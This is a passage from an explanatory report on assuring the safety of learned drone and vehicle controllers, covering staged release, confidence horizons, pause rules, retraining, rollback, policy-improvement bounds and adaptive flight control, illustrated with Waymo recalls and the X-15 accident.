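So replacing every driver at once would increase expected total harm by 72 percent, even though the car is probably safer. If the car did only 1 percent of all driving, expected total harm would rise by 0.72 percent, and the developers would soon have evidence of which possibility was true. They could then expand the car's use or withdraw it.

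David Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, reports that supporters of robotaxis now use the waiting argument against regulation in general. In the original study, a 20-year delay and no delay differ by 520,000 lives, or 26,000 per year of delay, but those figures cover all the country's cars. A company that tests for another three months delays only its own contribution. Kalra herself thinks the right answer probably lies between cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect, partly because of the risk of a backlash.

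For the delivery drone, the argument requires evidence that drone deliveries replace something more dangerous, such as van journeys. Without that evidence, it isn't clear that waiting leads to more deaths, although it does cost the company money.

### Why early risk depends on the chance of being wrong

Even a careful safety claim can be mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, include that possibility in the risk itself. Suppose an assessor has confidence $p_L$ that the failure probability is at most $q_L$, and is sure that it is no worse than $q_H$ even if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

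$$p_Lq_L+(1-p_L)\,q_H$$

The second term usually dominates. With 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most one per billion demands, and a worst case of one per 1,000, the bound is about one per 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate.

Suppose the drone team is 90 percent confident that the drone meets its target. If it is wrong, it relies on the field landings and assumes that the drone fails at most once in 600 landings. The bound is

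$$0.9\times0.00001+0.1\times\frac1{600}\approx0.00018$$

or one dangerous failure in about 5,700 landings. A fleet making 1,000 landings a day could then expect one about every six days, and a fleet making 150 a day, one every 38 days. Claiming one failure in a million instead of one in 100,000, with the same 90 percent confidence, would barely change the bound.

In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) calls the one-in-600 figure in such an argument a backup claim. A better backup claim reduces the risk at the start, so the team should keep evidence that would still hold if its main argument failed, such as the separate braking tests. Experience in service then gradually rules out the worst cases. An assessor who starts 80 percent confident in one failure per 100,000 demands needs 1,000 demands without an accident before the bound falls to one in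 10,000.

### How much further operation a clean record supports

Staged release uses each period of safe operation to justify a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how much larger the next period can be in their work on "confidence bootstrapping". They use the conservative form of Bayesian inference described earlier, which assumes the worst case consistent with one stated belief.

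Here the belief is that the system has no dangerous fault at all, with 92 percent confidence. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If the system does have a fault, let $x$ be the chance that it would have completed all its demands so far without a mishap.
2. The same system would complete $k$ times as many further demands without a mishap with probability $x^k$, so it would survive both periods with probability $x^{k+1}$.
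3. After a clean record, the confidence that the further demands will also go well is

$$\frac{0.92+0.08\,x^{k+1}}{0.92+0.08\,x}$$

4. Nobody knows $x$, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. For $k=5$ this is about 0.69, and the confidence is 95.2 percent.

A very frequent fault would already have caused a mishap, and a very rare one would probably not cause one in the next period either. The worst fault lies in between, and after 10,000 clean landings it would be one that causes a failure about once in 27,000 landings. Such a fault would have had a 69 percent chance of causing no failure so far, but would probably cause one within the next 50,000 landings.

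So a clean record supports 95 percent confidence in five times as much further operation, which Bishop and colleagues call the *confidence horizon*. With a constant fleet, it is also five times as long in calendar time. A growing fleet gets through the same amount of operation sooner. If the company adds drones at a steady rate, the total number of landings grows with the square of the time. After time $t$, the horizon $h$ must satisfy

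$$(t+h)^2=6t^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=(\sqrt6-1)\,t\approx1.45\,t$$

One clean year then supports about a year and five months more of operation. This holds however many drones the company adds each month, as long as it adds the same number every month.

Other starting beliefs give other horizons. These figures are all for 95 percent confidence in no mishap:

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation, as a multiple of the past | Further time with a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of the past |
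|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 100 | 9 |

In the last row, the assessor had nearly all the confidence before the system started operating. The clean record adds more in the middle rows, where the assessor starts with less confidence and requires less.

Speeding up production shortens the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a fleet that has grown steadily for five years has a horizon of 7.2 years. Doubling the production rate cuts the horizon to 5.8 years, and quadrupling the rate cuts it to 4.5. The effect is larger at the start of mass production. In another example, a company operates five vehicles for two years, then adds ten a month, and the horizon falls from ten years to about ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15 months.

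If a fleet's total landings grow exponentially, its horizon stays constant. If they double every month, for example, the horizon is always about 2.6 months.

### Applying the method to the drone fleet

The 1,800 clean field landings would support 9,000 more. At the planned 1,000 landings a day, the company would use those up in nine days, which is too short to investigate anything unusual. Suppose it wants a horizon of at least 60 days whenever it enlarges the fleet. It could then proceed like this:

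| Stage | Landings a day | Length | Clean landings beforehand | Horizon at this rate | Confidence in no dangerous failure up to the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 30 days | 1,800 | 60 days | 94% |
| 2 | 500 | 30 days | 6,300 | 63 days | 92% |
| 3 | 1,000 | open | 21,300 | 106 days | 86% |

Ending stage 1 early would shorten the horizon for stage 2. After ten days at 150 landings a day, the drone would have 3,300 clean landings, and the horizon at 500 a day would be 33 days. A scheduled increase in landings also shortens the horizon before the increase takes effect. If the company has committed to 500 landings a day from day 31, the horizon at the start of stage 1 is 39 days instead of 60.

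The last column is below 95 percent because nobody can be 92 percent sure that a neural network has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief could be reasonable for a simple, well-verified safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not for a self-driving car on public roads. The drone team might instead be 92 percent sure that the drone fails at most once in a million landings. This weaker belief barely changes the confidence over the 9,000 landings of the first horizon but lowers it considerably by stage 3, so the method is most useful early on. A drone that exactly met its target would have about a 10 percent chance of a dangerous failure in its first 10,000 landings and a 50 percent chance in its first 70,000, so a large fleet will have failures even if it is acceptably safe.

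As with the field tests, a clean record is evidence only about similar conditions. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a San Francisco robotaxi service that first operated in areas with a lower crash rate than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove more in dense areas, where the expected crash rate was over 30 percent above the average. In a closer example, two of Amazon's delivery drones crashed during tests in light rain because of a software problem, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*. Tests in dry weather could have missed the problem, however many landings they included. If the drone company opens in a rainier city, it should begin there at stage 1.

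A small fleet is also safer when many failures have the same cause. Suppose the controller fails in 1 percent of landings on the first frosty day of the year. A fleet making 1,000 landings that day would have about ten dangerous failures before anyone understood the problem, whereas a fleet making 150 would have one or two. Koopman and Widen raise this concern about self-driving cars, where the same software in every vehicle can cause many severe crashes at once.

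The target may need revising if growth continues. Amazon aims for its drones to deliver 500 million packages a year by 2029, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026). At one dangerous failure per 100,000 landings, a service of that size would have 5,000 dangerous failures a year.

### Running the controller without authority

Before stage 1, the company could run the learned controller on every drone while the conventional controller from week 1 does the landing. The drone would record the learned controller's commands without acting on them, as in the first step of the Simplex upgrades described earlier. Engineers often call this *shadow operation*.

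Running the learned controller in the background while the conventional one flies the drone exposes the software to real service conditions at almost no extra risk. In the earlier example, dirt blocked the height sensor in one landing in 5,000. The 1,800 field landings have only a 30 percent chance of including a blocked sensor, but a month of service at 1,000 landings a day would include about six. If the learned controller orders a fast descent each time while the conventional one levels off, engineers will see the disagreement in the logs and can replay the moment in the simulator to check whether the drone would have crashed. During the same month, they could measure how often commands arrive late and how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

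Shadow operation can't replace real landings, because the learned controller's commands have no effect. If it commands faster approaches, it would reach speeds and positions that the conventional controller never reaches, so the logs won't include them. When the two controllers' commands differ, the learned controller isn't always wrong. The 30,000 landings therefore don't count as clean landings in the calculation above, although they can justify more confidence at the start.

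### Near misses and fallback activations

Once the learned controller is landing the drones, dangerous failures should be too rare to guide decisions from week to week. Bishop and colleagues distinguish *lagging indicators*, which count actual harm, from *leading indicators*, which help predict how safe the system will be. Near misses and handovers to a human driver are leading indicators. Koopman and Wagner argue that because a new system's safety is uncertain, its developer must respond to near misses without waiting for crashes to accumulate. They also recommend linking each indicator to a claim in the *safety case*, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

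For example, suppose simulation predicts that the drone's fallback will take over once in 500 landings. Stage 1 has 4,500 landings, so the company should expect about nine activations. If the prediction is right, the chance of 18 or more is about 0.5 percent, so the company can decide beforehand to stop at the 18th. If the true rate is three times the prediction, this rule has a 97 percent chance of stopping the drones before the stage ends, after about 20 days on average. Checking the count every day doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm, because the count can't go down.

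An unusually low count also needs an explanation, since a monitor with a broken sensor never activates the fallback. Someone should examine every activation to find out what caused it and whether the drone was in danger. The company could also record other near misses, such as touchdowns more than 50 cm from the centre of the pad. Bishop and colleagues note that it is difficult to establish how such indicators relate to actual accidents. For example, the company could learn nothing about motor failures from a fall in off-centre landings.

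Indicators can also show that incidents share a cause. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and describes them as especially problematic when they concentrate the risk on vulnerable people. A company that watches only the overall rate could overlook a cluster of near misses at pads beside schools.

### When to pause

Waymo's experience in 2026 shows the importance of the conditions for resuming operation. On April 20, one of its cars slowed for a flooded road but did not stop. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company excluded more roads with a high flood risk the same day, while still working on a permanent repair. In May, it also paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handled construction zones. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides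 over safety* (2026) notes that the company was expanding quickly at the time and aimed to double its 500,000 weekly trips.

The freeway service later resumed. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and six days later California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that there had been no collisions or injuries. The regulator acted on a leading indicator, citing "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. Waymo paused its freeway service in every market and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The ban will last until the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. A similar demonstration before the service resumed might have exposed the fault earlier.

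The drone company should write its rules before stage 1, when nobody yet has a reason to explain an incident away:

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Any dangerous failure in stages 1 and 2, even if nobody is hurt | The conventional controller takes over all landings | The company understands the cause, and the count of clean landings restarts |
| 18th fallback activation in stage 1 | The conventional controller takes over all landings | The team explains the excess and corrects the simulator |
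| Two near misses with the same cause | All drones avoid those conditions | Tests in those conditions, including new ones that the developers haven't seen |
| Weather or pads outside the tested range | The conventional controller lands the affected drones | Field landings in the new conditions |

These rules assume that the conventional controller can handle every landing it takes over. If it can't, the drones have to stay on the ground.

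Stopping at the first dangerous failure is strict but not unreasonable. Over the 19,500 landings in the first two stages, the rule would have an 86 percent chance of stopping a drone ten times worse than the target, an 18 percent chance of stopping one that exactly met it, and a 2 percent chance of stopping one ten times better. The company might shorten the interruption by preparing for the investigation in advance, with complete logs and a replay tool, but it shouldn't relax the rule to meet a launch date in another city.

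In stage 3, even a drone that meets its target will have a dangerous failure every 100 days on average. The company should still investigate each one, and could return to the conventional controller if two happen in the first 30 days. The chance of two or more failures in that time is 4 percent if the drone exactly meets its target, and 80 percent if it is ten times worse. Somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the number of deliveries should have the authority to pause operation, and should also have to approve the restart.

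## Retraining and replacing a controller in service

Once the drone fleet is at full scale, the company will eventually want to change its controller. Suppose customers begin to put landing pads on flat roofs, where wind swirls over the edge. In 60 days the drones make 1,200 roof landings, 2 percent of the total, and the fallback takes over in 30 of them, or one in 40, compared with one in 500 elsewhere. The company hands roof landings to the conventional controller and starts work on a new version of the learned controller.

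### The retraining cycle

1. Collect field data. Engineers save the sensor readings, commands and software version from the 30 takeovers, along with a large sample of ordinary landings.
2. Reproduce the failures in simulation. They start the simulator from the recorded positions, speeds and winds and run the old controller. If the fallback takes over in most of the replays, the simulator probably contains the cause. If it doesn't, they have to add the swirling air first, because training can't fix a problem that never occurs.
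3. Retrain. They continue training the old policy on a mixture of roof and ordinary landings, then choose a checkpoint and freeze it.
4. Compare the versions. Both fly the same simulated landings and the same test pads.
5. Release the new version to a few drones, as in the first stage of the original release.
6. Watch both versions in service.
7. Extend the release, or roll back to the old version.

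Comparing a new policy with the one it would replace requires good records. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that manages robot policies and links each test to the candidate policy, its training data and the policy it would replace. Engineers can then tell whether the candidate is worse in general or fails in a part of the task that its training data barely covered. Each review ends with a recommendation to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, and a person must confirm any switch.

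Drones that keep the old version provide a useful comparison during the release, because a windy month affects both groups. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for a fleet of laboratory robots, and warns that a better fleet average can hide a regression on one type of hardware. Suppose a tenth of the drones have an older height sensor. The new version lowers the takeover rate from 0.2 to 0.1 percent on the other drones, but raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 percent on those with the older sensor. The fleet's average falls to 0.14 percent, even though the drones with the older sensor now need the fallback two and a half times as often.

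A small release limits both the harm and what the company can learn. If a tenth of the fleet flies the new version for 30 days, those aircraft make 3,000 landings, with about six takeovers at the old rate. A rule to roll back at the 12th takeover has a 2 percent chance of rejecting a version that is no different from the old one. It rejects a version that triples the takeover rate about 95 percent of the time, but one that doubles the rate only 54 percent of the time.

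Rolling back a controller means restoring its neural network and everything that has to match it. The same network can produce the wrong movement if another part of the software interprets its commands in different units. *Physical AI* therefore advises restoring a complete configuration that engineers have already validated, then checking the robot before it returns to work. It also notes that a rollback can't recover a sample that a robot has spilled.

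Testing a retrained controller before release gives the company a chance to avoid damage in service. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compared this approach with rolling back after release, using robot skills that are retrained repeatedly. One system ran the old and new versions for 30 fresh episodes each, and released the new one only if its average reward was within 10 percent of the old one's. Another released every version and rolled back when performance in service fell more than 15 percent below its recent median. The first system had no drop in service, while the second could respond only after a drop.

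That test would be too weak for the drone. A controller that fails on about 10 percent of landings could still complete thirty without a failure. Losses within the 10 percent allowance can also add up, since seven updates that each lost almost 10 percent of the reward would leave less than half the original. The company should compare each candidate with the original version as well as the latest one.

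### Why a fix can break something else

Retraining the network for roof landings changes parameters that it uses in every landing. The new policy might learn to descend faster to get through the swirling air over roofs, and then descend faster over gardens too. Including ordinary landings in the retraining makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A small regression in common conditions can cancel a large improvement in rare ones. Suppose the old version fails dangerously once in 5,000 roof landings and once in 100,000 landings elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is

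$$\frac{0.02}{5{,}000}+\frac{0.98}{100{,}000}=0.0000138$$

Eliminating the roof failures would reduce this by 0.000004. If the failure rate elsewhere rose to one in 71,000, that gain would disappear, and a field test of a few thousand landings would be too small to detect the change.

An update to Waymo's robotaxis caused a new fault in how they responded to school buses. The robotaxis use a learned driving system, not a pure reinforcement-learning controller, but testing an update poses a similar problem. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A software recall is a formal report of a defect, which the company can often fix remotely. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing lights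 or extended stop arms, then driven on too early.

The update of August 20, 2025 introduced this fault by changing how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in a school bus's way, and the feature moved the car on. Testing the predictions alone might not have exposed the fault, because it came from combining them with the older feature.

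Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and identified the first known case, on September 22, through its own monitoring. Engineers found the cause in October. The corrected software, first released on November 5, reached the last affected car on November 17. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA figures in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, so it covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the repair. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

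Violations continued after the first fix. In a letter to Waymo, Austin's school district counted 19, five of them after the company had assured it on November 5 that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). Those five don't prove that the fix failed, because some cars hadn't received it yet. A violation on January 12, 2026 is harder to explain that way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped and sent a remote worker a question: was this a school bus with active signals? The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

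In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate, because the violations had continued. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. It isn't yet clear how many of the later violations came from the original fault, and at least one, the January case, involved a human mistake.

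### A fault that no single update explains

The origin of the fault behind Waymo's recall for freeway construction zones is less clear. The amended filing of July 2, 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and software from March 2022 to May 2026. Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, but did not name a release that introduced either problem. The range of dates suggests a long-standing weakness, although a particular update could still have made it worse.

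In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on June 16 and started to resume service on June 25.

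The update did not end the problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo then filed another recall, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Straits Times reported on November 20 that the company was still working on the remedy.

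The drone team could make a similar mistake by testing its new controller only on replays of the 30 roof takeovers. It should also test the controller with different roof-edge heights, wind directions and approaches, and keep some of those variations out of training.

### High-confidence policy improvement

The company would like to know that a new policy is no worse before it flies at all. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, try to establish this from recordings made under earlier policies:

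1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's average return. The chance that the true average is below this bound is at most $\delta$, for example 5 percent.
4. Adopt the candidate only if the bound is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the old policy's average return. Otherwise the answer is "no solution found", and the old policy stays.

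Testing only one candidate on the reserved data avoids the problem of picking a lucky checkpoint. The harder part is to judge a policy that has never run. The method uses importance sampling, described earlier for weather conditions, but applies it to the policy's actions. If $R$ is the return of a recorded episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its weighted return is

$$X=R\times\prod_{t}\frac{\text{probability of action }t\text{ under the new policy}}{\text{probability of action }t\text{ under the old policy}}$$

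The symbol $\prod$ means that the ratios for all the steps are multiplied. If an episode has two steps, and the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the episode's return gets a weight of four.

A few episodes can have enormous weights, so the method caps each weighted return at a value $c$, chosen from a separate part of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so it doesn't make the bound too optimistic. With $n$ test episodes, the lower bound is

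$$\bar Y-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the capped returns and $s$ is their standard deviation. The candidate's estimated return has to exceed the old policy's by enough to cover both subtracted terms.

This takes a lot of data. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested the bound on a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 100,000 recorded episodes of 20 steps each, the new policy's estimated return was 0.191 and the 95 percent lower bound was 0.154, so the method could not have confirmed an improvement of less than about 24 percent. On the same data, a standard inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless because the return can't be negative.

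The drone's landings have about 1,000 steps instead of 20. If the new policy were 1 percent more likely to choose the recorded command at every step, the landing's weight would be $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and if it were 1 percent less likely, the weight would be about 0.00004. A frozen controller also usually doesn't vary its commands randomly, so its recordings don't show what happens when a drone does something else. The estimate would then be too low, and the company would keep the old policy however good the new one was.

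Thomas and colleagues also offer tighter bounds, which need less data but rely on assumptions that are usually false. One assumes that the average return follows a bell curve. Another, the *bootstrap*, estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded data. Both can be wrong more often than the stated 5 percent. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) used high-confidence policy improvement as a comparison method, but with settings that amounted to a confidence of 10 percent, or none at all, which is too low for a safety test.

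Repeating the procedure adds risk. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ updates to $k\delta$, where $\delta$ is the limit for each update. With weekly updates and a $\delta$ of 5 percent, the total limit would reach 100 percent after 20 weeks. Keeping it at 5 percent over a year would require a $\delta$ of about 0.1 percent and roughly twice as much data per update.

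The guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same, but retraining is often a response to change. If the company has no recordings from roofs, the method can't establish how a new policy will perform there.

### Comparing failures directly

A higher return doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous failures. The drone company can set the return to 1 for every safe landing and 0 for every dangerous failure, run the new policy in the simulator, and leave out the weights. The formula above then needs about 861,000 landings without a failure to show that the new policy meets the target, while the simpler 3/*n* rule needs 300,000. The formula needs more because it works for any kind of return and doesn't use the fact that each landing either passes or fails.

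A replacement rule must also allow for uncertainty about the old policy's performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a driving policy when the new policy's lower bound exceeds the old policy's estimated performance, but that estimate could be too low. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead calculates a lower bound on the new policy's improvement over the old one and adopts the new policy only if that bound is above zero.

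Suppose the old drone controller fails once in 100,000 simulated landings and the new one once in 200,000. To have a 90 percent chance of confirming the improvement with 95 percent confidence, the company would need about 5.1 million landings with each version, or 51 days of simulation in total. Testing both versions with the same gusts and starting positions reduces the number of landings needed. If the new version prevented half of the old version's failures and caused no others, 1.7 million landings each would be enough, or 17 days in total. A company with no launch deadline could wait that long, but the test would still show an improvement only in simulation.

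### How much of the old evidence carries over

The old controller may have made hundreds of thousands of real landings by the time it is replaced. Those landings are useful evidence about the new controller, even though they were made under a different policy. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the conservative Bayesian method described earlier to calculate how much such evidence supports the reliability of the replacement.

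In one of their examples, an assessor is 99 percent confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. That leaves a 1 percent doubt about the old system and a 10 percent doubt about the replacement. In the worst case the two doubts don't overlap, so there is an 11 percent chance that nothing supports the claim about the new system. The method then assumes that it fails every time. In the other 89 percent of cases, it fails as often as the claim allows. The expected failure rate is therefore

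$$0.11\times1+0.89\times0.001=0.11089$$

or about 11 percent. Clean tests quickly reduce this, because a system that always fails would not pass even one.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.513% | 0.171% | 0.135% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

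The worst-case expected failure rate never falls below 0.1 percent, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has said only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is no worse. Both statements would be true if each system failed exactly once in 1,000 demands, and the method always allows for that possibility.

The assessor can get below this floor with a stronger belief about the old system. For example, suppose the assessor also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the old system has no faults. With 90 percent confidence that the new system is no worse, the worst-case rate falls to 0.036 percent after 1,000 clean demands and 0.0037 percent after 10,000. That belief might be reasonable for a small, carefully verified program, but it would be hard to defend for a neural network.

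### The old record is not a safe starting point

Littlewood and colleagues warn that taking the old system's record as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse.

Suppose the assessor's beliefs about the old system range over many possible failure rates, with an average of about one in 1,000. Before any tests, using the same beliefs for the new system is the cautious choice. But after many tests without a failure, ordinary Bayesian updating shifts those beliefs further towards very low failure rates than the tests justify. If the old system was poor, the new one might be only just good enough to pass the tests, and if the old one was excellent, the new one might be no better.

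In one example, the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 clean demands is 0.0026 percent. Using the old system's distribution as the prior gives 0.0009 percent, which is about three times too optimistic. The assessor in this example is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, so a real assessor would have even less reason to use the old system's distribution.

Using old evidence can even make the cautious method require more failure-free demands than a fresh test. In a similar example with only 90 percent confidence in the replacement, the method needs 100,000 failure-free demands to support an expected failure rate of 0.0114 percent. A conventional test supports that rate as a 99 percent confidence limit after about 40,400. An expected rate and a confidence limit mean different things, but the comparison shows how much a 10 percent doubt can add to the evidence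 required.

### What justifies saying "no worse"

The calculation depends on the assessor's confidence in the replacement, so the company needs evidence to support that confidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system radically less reliable. They suggest several grounds for believing that a replacement is no worse than the system it replaces.

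One argument that an updated controller is no worse than the old one is that engineers have removed a known defect and changed nothing else. Salako and colleagues would base confidence in this argument on how often similar repairs have made things worse. The argument is weak for a retrained network, because retraining may have changed its behaviour in every situation.

Adding an independent safety monitor gives a stronger argument. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only when the old one would have failed, so its failure rate can't be higher. The drone company could use this argument if it kept the old network and added a rule that sends roof landings to the conventional controller. Most of the old record would still apply, as long as the rule worked and the conventional controller was at least as safe as the network on roofs.

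Suppose the company retrains the network anyway. It is 95 percent confident that the old version met the target of one failure in 100,000 landings, and 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse. After the new version completes 1,800 field landings without a failure, its worst-case expected failure rate is about one in 23,000. That is more than four times the target, but much lower than it would be without that prior confidence.

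This benefit shrinks if the company keeps updating. Each new version adds its own 10 percent doubt, and after ten updates the doubts could total more than 100 percent. In the worst case, the original record would then provide no support. Clean operation between updates restores some confidence, but only if each version stays in service long enough.

### How often to update

The fleet makes 7,000 landings a week. If the company releases a new version every week and counts only that version's landings, a clean week supports a failure rate below

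$$\frac{3}{7{,}000}\approx0.043\%$$

with 95 percent confidence. A fleet with that failure rate would have a dangerous failure every 2.3 days.

| Time on one version | Clean landings | Failure rate supported | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7,000 | 0.043% | 43 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 0.010% | 10 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 0.0033% | 3.3 |
| 300 days | 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A larger fleet would collect landings faster, but if the company accepts the same number of injuries, the target becomes proportionally stricter, so collecting enough landings would still take 300 days.

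The main argument for frequent updates is that they remove faults sooner. Waymo released its school-bus correction outside its normal schedule, which was reasonable because cars were already passing buses illegally. But routine updates can introduce faults. Suppose each weekly drone update has a 2 percent chance of adding a fault that causes one dangerous failure in 5,000 landings. The company would introduce about one such fault a year, and it would cause a dangerous failure after five days on average. With four updates a year, each with the same chance of a fault, the company would introduce one about every 12 years. Less frequent updates may be larger and therefore riskier, so the real difference could be smaller.

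The company can often deal with an urgent fault without changing the network. As long as the conventional controller handles roof landings, the learned controller's weakness there causes no failures, so the company can combine the roof improvement with other changes and test them together. It might plan one or two updates a year and make extra updates only for faults that it can't avoid by restricting where the drones fly.

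With two updates a year, no version would reach 300 days in service, and with one, a version would reach 300 days only about two months before its replacement. Most of the time, the safety argument would therefore depend partly on simulation, the fallback and whatever carries over from earlier versions. If the controller changed after every landing, the argument would have to depend on them almost entirely.

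## Learning while in operation

A controller that keeps learning in service changes too often to build up a safety record. Learning is therefore worth the risk only when the machine changes in ways that training didn't cover and nobody can install a tested replacement in time. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that meets unfamiliar terrain while its parts wear out.

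The delivery drone is easier to repair and update because it returns to its depot every day. Mechanics can replace a worn rotor there, and the company can install an update it has already tested. Damage during a flight is the main case that leaves no time for either.

Training can also prepare a controller for some changes. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, found that a single policy could learn to handle every version of a simulated robot when only its mass or friction varied. So they removed the robot's legs to create a problem that needed continual learning.

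### Adaptive flight control

Engineers built aircraft that adjusted their own controls decades before neural networks were practical. The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that first flew in 1959. One X-15 had a control system that changed its own *gains* during flight. A gain determines how far the control surfaces move for an error of a given size. The surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the gain has to be high there and lower in dense air.

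A simplified calculation shows why the wrong gain is dangerous. Suppose each correction changes an error $e$ to

$$(1-bk)\,e$$

where $k$ is the gain and $b$ is the effect of the control surfaces. In thin air, with $b=0.1$ and $k=10$, one correction removes the error completely. If the aircraft descends to where $b=0.25$ and the gain is still 10, each correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction. After five corrections, an error of 1 degree has grown to 7.6 degrees.

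On November 15, 1967, an electrical fault that began in an onboard experiment affected this X-15's guidance and control, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* describes how the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, later reached a position from which he could have recovered, but the adaptive system's gain was too high. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke up, and Adams died.

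*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* identifies the accident as the only fatal one in flight involving an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. The system had worked on earlier flights, but those flights provided little evidence about how it would behave after a fault like the one on Flight 3-65. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the accident in a detailed simulation and proposed an adaptive design that they could prove correct.

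In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 to test neural networks that kept learning during flight. The test team froze one of the tail surfaces to imitate damage. Learning generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but the pilots' corrections tended to set off a rolling oscillation. A learning controller changes how the aircraft responds to its pilot, so it can improve control of one motion while making another harder to control.

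### How much the controller may change

The risk depends on how much of the controller may change during service. The *adapter* mentioned in the table is a small module that engineers attach to a frozen network.

| What may change | Example on the drone | What engineers can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few numbers | An estimate of rotor thrust | The whole permitted range |
| The last layer or an adapter | 260 numbers that affect the motor commands | A sample of settings, and limits on the output |
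| The whole policy | Thousands of parameters | The fallback and monitor, but not the future policy |

A drone could estimate its thrust from the power it needs to hover. In the earlier example of worn rotors, a 15 percent loss of thrust halved the drone's braking. If the drone were descending at 3 m/s, the monitor would then have to switch to the fallback at about 3.2 metres instead of 2.0. Learning the thrust alone would prevent the hard landings that worn rotors could cause.

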